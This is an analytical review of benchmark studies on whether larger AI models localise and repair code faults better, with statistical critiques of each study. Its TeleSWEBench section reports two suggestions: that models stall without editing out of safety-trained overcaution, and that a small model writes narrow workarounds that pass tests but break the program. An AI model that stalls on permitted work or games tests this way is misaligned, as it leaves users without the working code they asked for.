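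In plain HTML, larger models still edit better than smaller ones in the same family, by 0.5 points for Pixtral, 1.1 for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. Repair results are less consistent, with gains of 3.0 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Pixtral, but a slight drop for Llama, from 5.8 at 11B to 5.7 at 90B. Xiao and colleagues conclude that larger models "consistently" do better, which is too strong for repair. Plain HTML has only 28 repair tasks, and if individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, two averages would have to differ by about 1.6 points to be distinguishable. Only Qwen's repair scores differ by that much.

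DesignBench has just two sizes per family, so it can't show where the gains stop. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WebUIBench*, tested six sizes of InternVL2.5, a family from 2024:

| Task (score out of 100) | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B | 38B | 78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page from a screenshot | 55.9 | 63.6 | 71.9 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| Editing code | 56.5 | 86.9 | 84.1 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
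| Correcting syntax errors | 61.9 | 92.1 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 |

Generation improves with model size up to 26B parameters and then levels off, while editing and correction improve mostly up to 4B. Lin and colleagues scored editing and correction by how closely the model's code matched the text of the right answer. A model that returned the original snippet almost unchanged could still score well, which would hide differences between the larger models. Correcting a syntax error is also much easier than finding a display fault from a screenshot.

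DesignBench's smaller models look weakest at identifying faults. When Xiao and colleagues asked models to identify the type of fault, accuracy rose with model size from 1% to 29% for Llama, from 8% to 34% for Qwen and from 22% to 34% for Pixtral. But identifying a fault is a different skill from fixing it. Llama 11B identified about 1% of the faults in plain HTML, yet its repairs scored as well as those of Llama 90B.

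In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran newer models on DesignBench's tasks. For almost all of the models, more than 95% of edits and repairs compiled, but their repairs matched the reference changes by less than 50%. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores to difficulty in finding the right code and changing only that, though some mismatches may be valid alternative fixes.

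## Finding the faulty code from a screenshot

DesignBench's repair tasks give the model the code of the faulty page. A bug report in a large project usually contains only a description and perhaps a screenshot, and the faulty code could be in any of thousands of files. *MM-IssueLoc* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find that code, without asking them to repair it.

Zhan and colleagues collected 652 issues, fault reports or requests from public GitHub projects, along with the code change that resolved each one. The issues cover 23 programming languages and include 1,050 images, such as screenshots of interfaces, error messages and logs. They identified the correct files for every issue and the correct functions for 343 of them. They scored the systems by Acc@K, which requires every correct location to be among the top K guesses.

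GPT-5.2 in the OpenHands agent framework has the best file Acc@5, at 39.0%. On functions, the best agent reaches an Acc@10 of 22.4%, and the best retriever, a model that only ranks code, reaches 33.9%. Some of that difference arises because an agent has to write out each function's name exactly, while a retriever ranks a ready-made list.

### How a retriever ranks files

An embedding retriever converts the issue into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and converts each file in the project into another. It then ranks the files by cosine similarity:

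cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the issue's vector and d is a file's vector. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a retriever that Alibaba built from its Qwen3-VL models. The model processes an input's text and images together, followed by an end marker, and its internal state at that marker becomes the input's vector. The 2B version has 28 layers and produces vectors of 2,048 numbers, while the 8B version has 36 layers and produces vectors of 4,096. The files' vectors don't depend on the issue, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them. But the model never processes the issue and a file together, so it can't check whether a particular function could have caused the fault.

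Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned both sizes on other issues with known answers, using about 13,000 examples for files and then about 14,000 for functions. In each example, the model compares the correct answer with wrong ones from the same project, chosen because the original 8B model had ranked them highly. Training reduces this loss:

L = −log [ e^(q·p/τ) / (e^(q·p/τ) + Σ e^(q·n/τ)) ]

The vector p belongs to the correct answer, the sum runs over the wrong answers n, and τ is 0.05. All vectors have length 1, so q·p is the cosine similarity. The fraction in brackets is the correct answer's share of the total weight. With a single wrong file, the correct file gets 73% of the weight if its similarity is 0.60 and the wrong file's is 0.55. If the gap widens to 0.10, it gets 88%.

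### Two sizes of the same retriever

| Measure (%) | 2B | 8B | Fine-tuned 2B | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File Acc@1 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| File Acc@3 | 23.2 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 27.6 |
| File Acc@5 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Function Acc@5 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 22.7 |
| Function Acc@10 | 30.9 | 32.7 | 32.4 | 33.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the 8B model scores slightly higher than the 2B on every measure. Fine-tuning raises the 2B's file Acc@5 to 209 issues, which equals the original 8B's score, and raises the 8B's by only five issues. On functions, the fine-tuned 2B leads the fine-tuned 8B by nine issues at Acc@5 but trails it by about five at Acc@10.

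None of the gaps between sizes in this table exceeds sampling error if the scores are treated as independent. Scores near 32% on 652 issues would have to differ by about 5 points, and function scores on 343 issues by 6 to 7. In an issue-by-issue comparison, the original 8B's 18-issue lead on files would be significant if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 80 issues. A five-issue lead can't be significant at the 5% level however few issues they differ on, so the switch in order between the top five and top ten functions is no reason to think that the 2B is better at finding functions.

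The results also don't rule out a useful advantage for the larger model. After fine-tuning, the 8B model's true lead on file Acc@5 could be between about −4 and +6 points.

Zhan and colleagues also used different batch sizes, 128 examples for the 2B and 64 for the 8B, with the same learning rates and number of passes through the data. The 8B therefore received twice as many updates, each based on half as many examples. Under the published loss, which includes only wrong answers chosen in advance, batch size doesn't affect how many wrong answers each example is compared against, although it does in some contrastive training. Without a run at matched batch sizes, it isn't clear which model the difference favoured.

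The 8B's results depend heavily on what it has just trained on. After the first stage, which used only files, its file Acc@5 was 35.1%, the best of any retriever in the study. But its function Acc@10 had dropped from 32.7% to 20.7%, while the 2B's had dropped only from 30.9% to 27.4%. That left the 2B ahead on functions by 6.7 points, just over the threshold. Training on functions then put the 8B back ahead on functions but lowered its file accuracy by 2.3 points. When Zhan and colleagues left images out of the training data, the 8B again trailed the 2B on functions, 27.1% to 31.2%. Because the results vary this much with training, the final comparison is weak evidence of what either size can do.

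### What the images contribute

Removing the images at test time lowers the fine-tuned 2B's file Acc@5 by 4.9 points, to 27.1%, and the 8B's by 4.4 points, to 28.4%. These are losses of 32 and 29 issues, so there is no sign that the larger model benefits more from the images. That is a little surprising, since Qwen3-VL-8B also has a larger vision encoder than the 2B.

Each loss is close to the 5-point threshold for independent scores, but both are probably real because each compares a model with itself on the same issues. The losses may still overstate how much information the images hold, because both models were trained on issues with images, and text-only issues are also less like their training data.

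Agents benefit less consistently from images. In OpenHands, images raise GPT-5.2's score by 0.3 points and lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.9. In AgentLess, a framework with fixed stages, images raise GPT-5.2's score by 2.7 points. But GPT-5.2 in AgentLess with images scores 29.6% in one of the study's experiments and 28.2% in another, so about half of that gain could be variation between runs.

Zhan and colleagues also had a vision-language model convert each image into text, listing details such as visible words, error messages and interface elements. When this text replaced the images, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rose from 25.7% to 35.0% in a framework called LocAgent. With both the text and the images, it scored 23.4%. The increase to 35.0% is well beyond sampling error, so the images contained useful information that the agent had failed to extract. Replacing images with text did not help every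 model, and GPT-5.2 fell from 19.1% to 16.1% in the same framework. How a framework passes on a screenshot can matter more than the difference between a 2B and an 8B retriever.

Misleading images do little harm. The benchmark includes 55 issues with images that point to the wrong part of the code. Zhan and colleagues planted most of these images. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands has a file Acc@5 of 34.5% on these issues and 36.1% on the 202 issues whose images are rated vital. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but an agent that relied heavily on images would probably show a wider gap.

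### Many edits, and the gap with text benchmarks

Accuracy falls sharply when the fix involves many files. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands has a file Acc@10 of 83.1% on the easy issues, which have the fewest changed files, and 2.8% on the 176 hard ones. The fine-tuned 8B retriever drops from 74.2% to 4.0%.

Strict scoring accounts for some of this. If a system had an independent 80% chance of finding each of eight correct files, it would find all eight only 17% of the time. The agent's instructions also limited it to reading two or three files and taking eight actions, which is very little for a change that spans a project. Hard issues make up 27% of the benchmark, and since almost no system solves them, they can't help distinguish a larger model from a smaller one.

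Text-only reports show a similar decline. Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *SweRank* that LocAgent's accuracy on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, fell from 82.0% to 47.1% when the fix involved two or three functions instead of one. Their own 7B retriever scored 77.1% on those issues, but every system scored below 10% when the fix involved more than five functions.

The number of edits may also explain much of the gap between text and visual benchmarks. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands has a file Acc@5 of 90.2% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks include images, the best system that Zhan and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, reaches 43.1%. They take this as evidence that current systems struggle with visual reports. But Sonnet scored 45.1% when they removed the images, so difficulty reading the images can't be the main reason for the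 gap. Verified also covers only 12 Python projects, and many models have probably seen the fixes in training. On MM-IssueLoc's easy issues, which also have images, GPT-5.2 scores 83.1% (at Acc@10), not far below its score on Verified.

### Text-only retrievers

SweRank's small and large retrievers were built from different starting models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The small one started from CodeRankEmbed, a code-search model with 137 million parameters, and the large one from a 7B text-embedding model based on Qwen2. On MM-IssueLoc, the large retriever is far ahead at finding files, with an Acc@5 of 26.7% against 10.7%, but barely ahead at finding functions, with an Acc@10 of 27.8% against 26.2%. The different starting models could explain either result.

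Reddy, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SweRank+*, provide a much better comparison. They started from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding and fine-tuned both on the same collection of issues in ten programming languages. These are the function Acc@10 scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | 0.6B | 8B | Fine-tuned 0.6B | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PolyBench | 37.2 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 53.7 |
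| SWE-bench Multilingual | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 62.8 | 71.5 | 76.3 | 86.9 |
| LocBench | 47.3 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 65.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.4 | 65.2 | 71.8 | 76.4 |

The fine-tuned 0.6B model beats the original 8B on all five benchmarks, much as the fine-tuned 2B caught up with the original 8B on MM-IssueLoc. But fine-tuning helps the 8B about as much as the 0.6B, so the 8B's average lead barely changes, from 7.7 points before fine-tuning to 7.6 after.

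These results could help explain the near-tie on MM-IssueLoc. Going from 0.6B to 8B is almost four doublings, so the fine-tuned 8B model's lead is about 2 points per doubling. At that rate, the two doublings from 2B to 8B would add about 4 points, too few to detect reliably on MM-IssueLoc. The visual task may therefore benefit from size as much as the text one.

A reranker takes the issue and the retriever's best candidates and puts the candidates in a better order. Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 for this in the original SweRank study. On SWE-bench Lite, function Acc@5 was 73.7% at 3B, 75.6% at 7B and 81.4% at 32B. Most of the gain came between 7B and 32B, though only the gap between 3B and 32B exceeds the threshold of about 7 points.

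### Agents trained to search

Several groups have trained search agents at more than one size. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 models only a command line. RepoNavigator, from *One Tool Is Enough* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), uses Qwen2.5 models with a single tool that jumps to where the code defines a given name. RepoSearcher, from *Tool-integrated Reinforcement Learning for Repo Deep Search* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), has tools for listing a project's files and looking up particular classes and functions.

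The usual measure for these agents is F1, which combines precision (P, the share of named locations that are correct) with recall (R, the share of correct locations that the agent names): F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Unlike Acc@K, it gives partial credit. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified after training:

| Agent | Sizes | File F1 (%) | Function F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScout | 1.7B → 4B → 14B | 55.5 → 68.5 → 68.6 | 28.2 → 36.8 → 40.3 |
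| RepoNavigator | 7B → 14B → 32B | 51.6 → 58.9 → 67.8 | 27.5 → 29.2 → 34.1 |
| RepoSearcher | 7B → 32B | 31.6 → 32.9 | 27.4 → 29.1 |

CodeScout's file score stops rising at 4B, but not on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, the 14B scores almost 5 points higher than the 4B on both files and functions. On SWE-bench Pro, it scores 1.9 points higher on files and 0.3 lower on functions. The models were also trained differently. The 14B trained on six times as many issues as the 4B but had four rounds of commands per search, while the 4B had six. The 1.7B was first trained to imitate the 14B's successful searches.

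Before training, Qwen3-14B had a lower file F1 on Verified than Qwen3-4B (43.1% against 49.7%) because it named too many files. Its recall was much higher (71% against 53%), but only 36% of the files it named were correct, compared with 50% for the 4B. Training the models to name a more suitable number of files was enough to remove this inverse scaling in F1.

RepoNavigator is the cleanest comparison of the three, because Zhang and colleagues trained every size for one pass on the same 4,000 or so issues. Its scores rise at each step up to 32B, including on SWE-bench Pro, where file F1 goes from 39.7% to 49.7% to 57.6%. The set-up may understate the benefit of size. Zhang and colleagues kept only training issues on which the untrained 7B had at least some success in 16 attempts, so the larger models may have had less to learn from them.

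RepoSearcher's F1 hardly changes with size because the agent returns a list of fixed length. When one file is correct and the agent names five, precision can't exceed 20%. Recall is more informative. Zhang and colleagues report that it rises from 84.1% at 7B to 89.3% at 32B for files, and from 63.3% to 69.5% for functions. Training narrowed the gap in file recall from 18 points to 5.2. Both models were trained partly on searches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sharing a teacher could well bring a small model closer to a large one.

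Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) argue in *A^2Agent* that detailed feedback during training matters more than model size. They rewarded their agent for each step that uncovered a correct location, as well as for its final answer, and their 4B model beat RepoNavigator's 32B model. That comparison is weak evidence because RepoNavigator uses an older generation of Qwen models and a different tool. CodeScout-4B is a fairer comparison because it started from the same Qwen3 model. Kim and colleagues' agent scores 4.1 points higher than CodeScout-4B on files and 1.8 points higher on functions. CodeScout-14B scores 3.5 points higher than CodeScout-4B on functions but almost no higher on files. So on this benchmark, their claim holds for finding files but not functions.

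The size at which extra parameters stop helping varies. In these text-only results, the earliest plateau is at 4B, for finding files on one benchmark, while RepoNavigator is still improving at 32B. For issues with screenshots, the results only go up to 8B and are too noisy to show a plateau. Fine-tuning a small retriever is still a better first step than moving to a larger model, since it can match or beat an untuned model 4 to 13 times its size.

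A small model that finds the right code may still be unable to fix it. When Sutawika and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the correct code locations for the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its resolve rate rose from 13.4% to 19.6%. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 45.2% without this help, so the correct locations closed less than a fifth of the gap between the two models. The larger model also has specialised training in programming, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

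## Finding files and fixing them, scored separately: the TeleSWEBench study

In *TeleSWEBench*, Gajjar, Mamaghani and colleagues (2026) scored localisation and repair separately. Their 734 tasks all come from the history of srsRAN 5G, an open-source C++ program for running 5G mobile networks.

Each task starts from a change the project's developers made. Language models read the change and wrote instructions for reproducing it, at up to three levels of detail. The 142 easy tasks give the file paths, the lines and the exact code to remove and insert. The 279 medium tasks explain the change and name the affected files or parts of the program. The 313 difficult tasks state only a goal, so the model being tested has to find the files itself.

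The first stage compares the files the model edited with those the developers edited, and an exact match requires the two sets to be identical. This standard is harsh because the median task involves four to seven files, depending on the level. The second stage evaluates only the exact matches, running the project's own tests and using the language model Gemma 4 31B to judge whether the patch does the same job as the developers' version.

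Gajjar and colleagues ran most of their experiments in Aider, an open-source agent framework, with a limit of 300 seconds per task.

### A 1.5B model level with a 397B one

The study includes one true same-family pair, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion and 35 billion total parameters. It also includes the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family specialised in programming. These are the shares of runs with an exact match, in percent:

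| Model | Easy | Medium | Difficult | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.0 | 25.0 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.8 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 17.4 |

Within Qwen3.5, the 397B model is far ahead of the 35B on easy and medium tasks. On difficult tasks, the percentages amount to about four exact matches for the 397B and three for the 35B, which is too few to compare.

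The 1.5B model leads the 397B by 3.4 points overall, just under the roughly 3.9 needed to distinguish them, but its leads on easy and difficult tasks are significant. Even a tie would be surprising, since the 397B has about 260 times as many parameters.

Most of the explanation is that the small model edits more often. The 397B made no edit at all in 58.7% of runs, the 35B in 82.6% and the 1.5B in 37.8%. Leaving those runs out gives a different picture (approximate figures, in percent):

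| | Qwen3.5 397B | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an edit | 41 | 17 | 62 |
| Exact match, among runs with an edit | 34 | 20 | 28 |
| At least one right file, among runs with an edit | 77 | 71 | 44 |

When the 1.5B model edits something, it misses every correct file more than half the time. The 397B model does so much less often. If success only required editing one correct file, the 397B would lead 32.0% to 27.3% across all runs, though that gap is also within sampling error.

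The 397B edits less than half the time and may do so mainly in the clearer cases, so the 34% is not a reliable estimate of what it would score if it always made an edit.

The same calculation applies to the two Qwen3.5 models. The 397B edits 2.4 times as often as the 35B and, when it edits, is 1.7 times as likely to pick exactly the right files. So more than half of its fourfold advantage comes from editing more often.

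### Why so many runs end without an edit

Such high rates are unusual. In *HarnessX* (2026), runs that attempt no edit make up only 6% of the failures on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while incomplete fixes make up 62%.

Gajjar and colleagues' results don't fit well with their suggestion that safety training has made larger models too cautious, so that they hesitate to change a dense and unfamiliar codebase. The larger Qwen3.5 model is less hesitant than the smaller one. Caution about complicated code should also be weakest on the easy tasks, whose descriptions specify every change, but both Qwen3.5 models, Kimi K2.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS more often failed to edit on easy tasks than on medium ones.

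Aider's instructions may explain more. In one run that Gajjar and colleagues reproduce, Kimi K2.5 lists all five files that need changing, then stops to wait for the user to add them to the chat. One of Aider's standard prompts, copied in elifuzz's *Aider*, instructs the model to name any files it needs, ask the user to add them, end its reply and wait. Aider gets one reply per message and depends on a person to continue, according to Chimera's *Aider*, a description of the framework. In an unattended run, a model that follows the prompt can therefore score zero for finding the files even if it has named them all.

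The small model may never have received that instruction, which is in Aider's prompts for editing parts of files but not in its prompt for rewriting whole files. Aider's *Editing format* says lesser-known models get the whole-file format by default because it is the easiest to follow. Gajjar and colleagues don't report which format each model used or whether they set Aider to accept requests for files automatically. Aider's *FAQ* says that when the user agrees to add a file, Aider submits the original request again, so automatic acceptance might have led many of these runs to produce edits.

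A model's edit can also fail because the framework can't apply the format it is written in. Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026) reports that switching Aider from partial edits to whole files alone raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's score from 0 to 100 on one small exercise. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 14B failed with both formats. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that the best format depends on both the model's scale and the task, so any single format favors some sizes over others.

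This kind of failure can also hold back the smaller model. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) let agents edit code by naming a function or class instead of reproducing its text exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of GPT-5 Nano's runs that produced an empty patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%, and its resolve rate rose by 20.8 points. The frontier models in the study gained only 1.2 to 5.0 points. Much of the smaller model's apparent lack of repair skill was trouble with the editing tool.

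A weaker model may also stop before it attempts an edit. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model in one framework. Requiring the agent to keep an explicit plan helped the weaker models mainly by keeping their runs going long enough to attempt an edit, but for the stronger ones it mostly saved money.

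The 300-second limit has little effect on the exact-match rates of the 397B and 35B models. Gajjar and colleagues excluded timed-out runs from the first-stage results, and the published percentages fit 649 remaining runs for the 397B and 706 for the 35B. Counting the missing runs as failures would lower the rates only to 12.4% and 3.4%. The limit matters more for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, whose percentages fit about 415 and 271 runs, so their scores cover only the tasks they finished in time.

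Differences in how the models ran are harder to assess. The 1.5B ran on a local computer, while the others ran on Nautilus, a shared research platform where connections sometimes dropped. If a dropped connection ended a run without registering as a timeout, the run would look like a decision not to edit. This could have favoured the 1.5B, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two Qwen3.5 models.

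The number of bits used to store each parameter is an unlikely cause. Both Qwen3.5 models used 8 bits, while the 1.5B used 4. Using fewer bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so it would have put the 1.5B at a disadvantage.

Aider's instructions and edit formats are therefore the most likely reason for much of the small model's apparent strength, though nobody has tested this directly. An easy test would be to rerun every model with the same edit format and accept requests for files automatically.

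### Whether the edits work

The small model's edits are mostly poor. Of its exact matches, 57.7% pass the project's tests, but the judge accepts none. The 397B's exact matches pass the tests less often, at 46.2%, but the judge accepts 13.2% of them. The 6.6% that satisfy both checks amount to about six patches, or less than 1% of the 397B's counted runs.

Gajjar and colleagues think the small model writes narrow workarounds that satisfy the tests but break the wider program. They matched existing tests to tasks by file name and don't describe checking, as SWE-bench does, that the tests fail on the old code, so an edit that compiles and changes almost nothing could also pass.

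The judge is unreliable too, as only 64% of its verdicts are accurate overall. But a judge making random mistakes at that rate would have accepted a few dozen of the small model's roughly 100 patches, even if all of them were bad. This judge accepted none, which suggests that the patches were obviously inadequate or that it consistently rejected them because of something about how this model writes patches.

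GLM-4.7 has the highest share of exact matches that satisfy both the tests and the judge, at 25%. This is also the study's least certain result, because the model's percentages imply only four exact matches, of which a single patch satisfied both.

### The same model in OpenHands and Claude Code

Gajjar and colleagues also ran the 397B in OpenHands and Claude Code. Among exact matches, both frameworks produced better patches than Aider. But Claude Code had a lower exact-match rate than Aider, which they attribute to Claude Code often making no changes. This lower rate may partly explain its better patches, if its exact matches were on easier tasks.

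Claude Code can open files itself, so Aider's instruction to wait can't explain Claude Code's inaction. Some of the inaction may therefore come from the model, as Gajjar and colleagues believe. The time limit is another possible cause, because an agent that explores the code over many steps has less time left to change it.

TeleSWEBench didn't test the 35B or the 1.5B in these frameworks. The small model's good results therefore come only from Aider and may not hold elsewhere.

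### Localisation and repair with four base models

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SGAGENT*, measured localisation and repair in a system where failure to edit is less of a concern. SGAgent divides the work among three agents that use the same language model. The first finds up to five suspicious places in the code, the second looks at related code and suggests how to fix the problem, and the third writes and tests several patches. Zhang and colleagues kept the system the same and changed the model, using the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

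| Model | Resolve rate (%) | File accuracy (%) | Function accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.7 | 71.0 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.7 | 77.7 | 51.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 81.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.7 | 88.7 | 57.2 |

Accuracy here is the number of files in both the system's list and the developers' list, divided by the number in either list. A system that finds the one correct file but also lists a wrong one gets partial credit of 50%.

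The resolve rate rises by 28 points from the weakest model to the strongest, while file accuracy rises by about 18 and function accuracy by 12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the fault depends less on the base model than suggesting and writing the fix does.

For files, that conclusion depends on how improvement is measured. File accuracy starts at 71%, so it has less room to rise than the share of tasks resolved. The file error rate falls from 29.0% to 11.3%, a 61% reduction, while the share of unresolved tasks falls from 67.3% to 39.3%, a 42% reduction. By relative reduction, finding files improved more than repair did. The earlier conclusion holds up better for functions, where the error rate falls by only 22%.

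The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better evidence that repair can improve without much change in localisation. Their function accuracy differs by 0.7 points and their file accuracy by 3.5, yet Claude's resolve rate is 13.6 points higher, well beyond sampling error. A similar pattern appears when the model is held constant. Without the second agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resolve rate falls from 51.3% to 38.0%, while its file and function accuracy each fall by less than a point.

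These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the four models come from three companies and the two Claude models are different generations. SGAgent shows that a better model can improve repair more than function localisation, but the improvement could come from training as easily as from extra parameters.

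## Large and small commercial models on visual and multi-file repairs

Commercial model families allow a closer comparison of sizes than SGAgent's mix of models from different companies, because two tiers that a company releases at about the same time probably share much of their design and training. Anthropic sells Claude in tiers called Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, in rising order of price. Google sells Gemini as Flash and Pro, and OpenAI sells mini versions of many of its models.

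None of these companies publishes parameter counts for its commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes the training data and training stages but not the model's size. Comparisons by size therefore have to rely on price and rank.

### What a price shows about size

Larger models cost more to run, so within one generation the more expensive tier is very probably the larger one. The price doesn't show how much larger it is, because price also depends on hardware, demand and the profit the company wants. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. That is 20% less than Opus 5, but the model isn't necessarily 20% smaller.

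Comparing tiers from different generations is much riskier. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 cost the same per token, yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agentic coding test. A gain that large within one tier could easily outweigh any effect of model size.

Products built on the same model can score differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. In R&D World's (2026) table of developers' results, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scores 84.3%. Model size can't explain this gap, which could come from safeguards interrupting some runs or from chance.

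### Repairing faults shown in images

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) applies the SWE-bench method to software with visual output. Its 619 tasks come from a search of about 135,000 proposed changes to 17 popular JavaScript projects, including libraries for charts, maps and diagrams. Each task has an image or video in the issue report or the tests. The test split has 517 tasks from 12 of the projects, and the development split has 102 from the other five.

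The model receives the report, its images and the code. In 69 tasks, some of the hidden tests render a page and compare it with the expected image pixel by pixel. Of the 862 images in the reports, 401 are website screenshots and 194 are screenshots of code. The median fix edits two files in a project of about 1,800. Yang and colleagues estimated that 44% of the tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of SWE-bench Verified.

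They also judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks that had them. But removing the images from the development split lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resolve rate in one framework only from 16% to 13%, or about three tasks. A gap between two models on this benchmark could therefore come mostly from coding ability rather than vision.

The best system in the original study resolved 12.2% of the test split. Claude Opus 4.8 has since scored 38.4%, and Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 59.4%. Both models belong to the same tier, so the 21-point gain comes from a new generation and is not evidence about size.

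### o3 and o4-mini

Few SWE-bench Multimodal results compare two model tiers of the same generation. The clearest pair is OpenAI's o3 and the cheaper o4-mini, released on the same day in April 2025. *VisualRepair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both models in two frameworks.

The older framework, GUIRepair, has the model write code that reproduces the fault in the image. It then renders the result of each generated patch and has the model check whether the fault is gone. VisualRepair adds tools for different kinds of image, such as extracting key frames from an animation or reading the text in a code screenshot. It then has the model mark three regions that might show the fault and crops each at three levels of zoom. The model writes one patch from each of the nine crops and one from the whole image. VisualRepair discards patches that don't compile and, where it can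 render the page, those that leave the picture unchanged.

| Tasks | Framework | Resolved by o3 | Resolved by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test split (517) | GUIRepair | 186 (36.0%) | 175 (33.8%) |
| Development split (102) | GUIRepair | 32 (31.4%) | 32 (31.4%) |
| Development split (102) | VisualRepair | 37 (36.3%) | 36 (35.3%) |

The two models are level on the development split. On the test split, o3 leads by 2.1 points, well below the 5.8 points needed for a significant difference between two independent scores. In a task-by-task comparison, that 11-task lead would be significant only if the models' results differed on fewer than about 30 tasks. Both runs solved the same core of 137 tasks, so their results differ on at most 87, which is too loose a limit to show whether the lead is significant.

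There are three reasons to expect a small gap between o3 and o4-mini here even if size matters. Judging by its name, o4-mini may have had newer training than o3. GUIRepair also generates 40 patches per issue and picks one, so a less reliable model has many chances to produce a good patch. An agent with a single attempt might show a wider gap. Finally, many of the tasks don't distinguish between good models. On OpenLayers, a mapping library, five leading systems each resolve 74 to 77 of the 79 tasks.

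The choice of framework matters far more than the choice between o3 and o4-mini. With o3, a simpler framework, Agentless Lite, resolves 137 tasks on the test split, and VisualRepair resolves 196 (37.9%). That difference of 59 tasks is more than five times the gap between the two models. Without its image tools and region marking, VisualRepair drops to 151.

A model's generation matters too. In GUIRepair, GPT-4o resolved 14 of the 102 development tasks, fewer than half as many as o4-mini. GPT-4o is presumably the larger model, but it came out earlier and lacks o4-mini's training in step-by-step reasoning.

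### SWE-Bench Pro and larger changes

Repairs to a visual interface often involve only a file or two. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tests larger changes, with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and no fixes of ten lines or fewer. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in 4.1 files. The researchers released 731 of the tasks. They report scores on another 276, drawn from startups' private code, but do not release them. They are withholding the remaining 858 to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

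Human writers clarified each task description and listed the behaviour the tests require, along with the names of any new functions the tests call. Without these additions, GPT-5's resolve rate falls from 25.9% to 8.4%, partly because the tests then reject sound solutions that use other names. The additions can also make localisation easier, as in the example Deng and colleagues print, where the requirements name the files to edit.

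All the pairs below ran in the SWE-agent framework. The last column is the gap that two independent scores would need to be distinguishable.

| Larger tier | Smaller tier | Tasks | Resolve rates (%) | Gap (points) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Public | 43.6, 39.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Public, with limits | 22.7, 17.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
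| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Private startup code | 17.8, 9.1 | 8.7 | 5.7 |

Haiku 4.5 trails Sonnet 4.5 by about 30 of 731 tasks. That gap is within sampling error for independent scores, but both models attempted the same tasks. The lead would be significant if their results differed on fewer than about 230 tasks, which is quite plausible for two models from the same family. Sonnet 4.5 is therefore probably a little better.

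Opus 4.1 has a clearer lead over Sonnet 4, but it is a slightly later release, and Deng and colleagues limited both models to 50 turns and $2 per task on the public tasks. Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits and 42.7% in their main results, which apparently had no such spending limit. There is no matching score for Opus 4.1, so its lead without the spending limit could be larger, smaller or absent.

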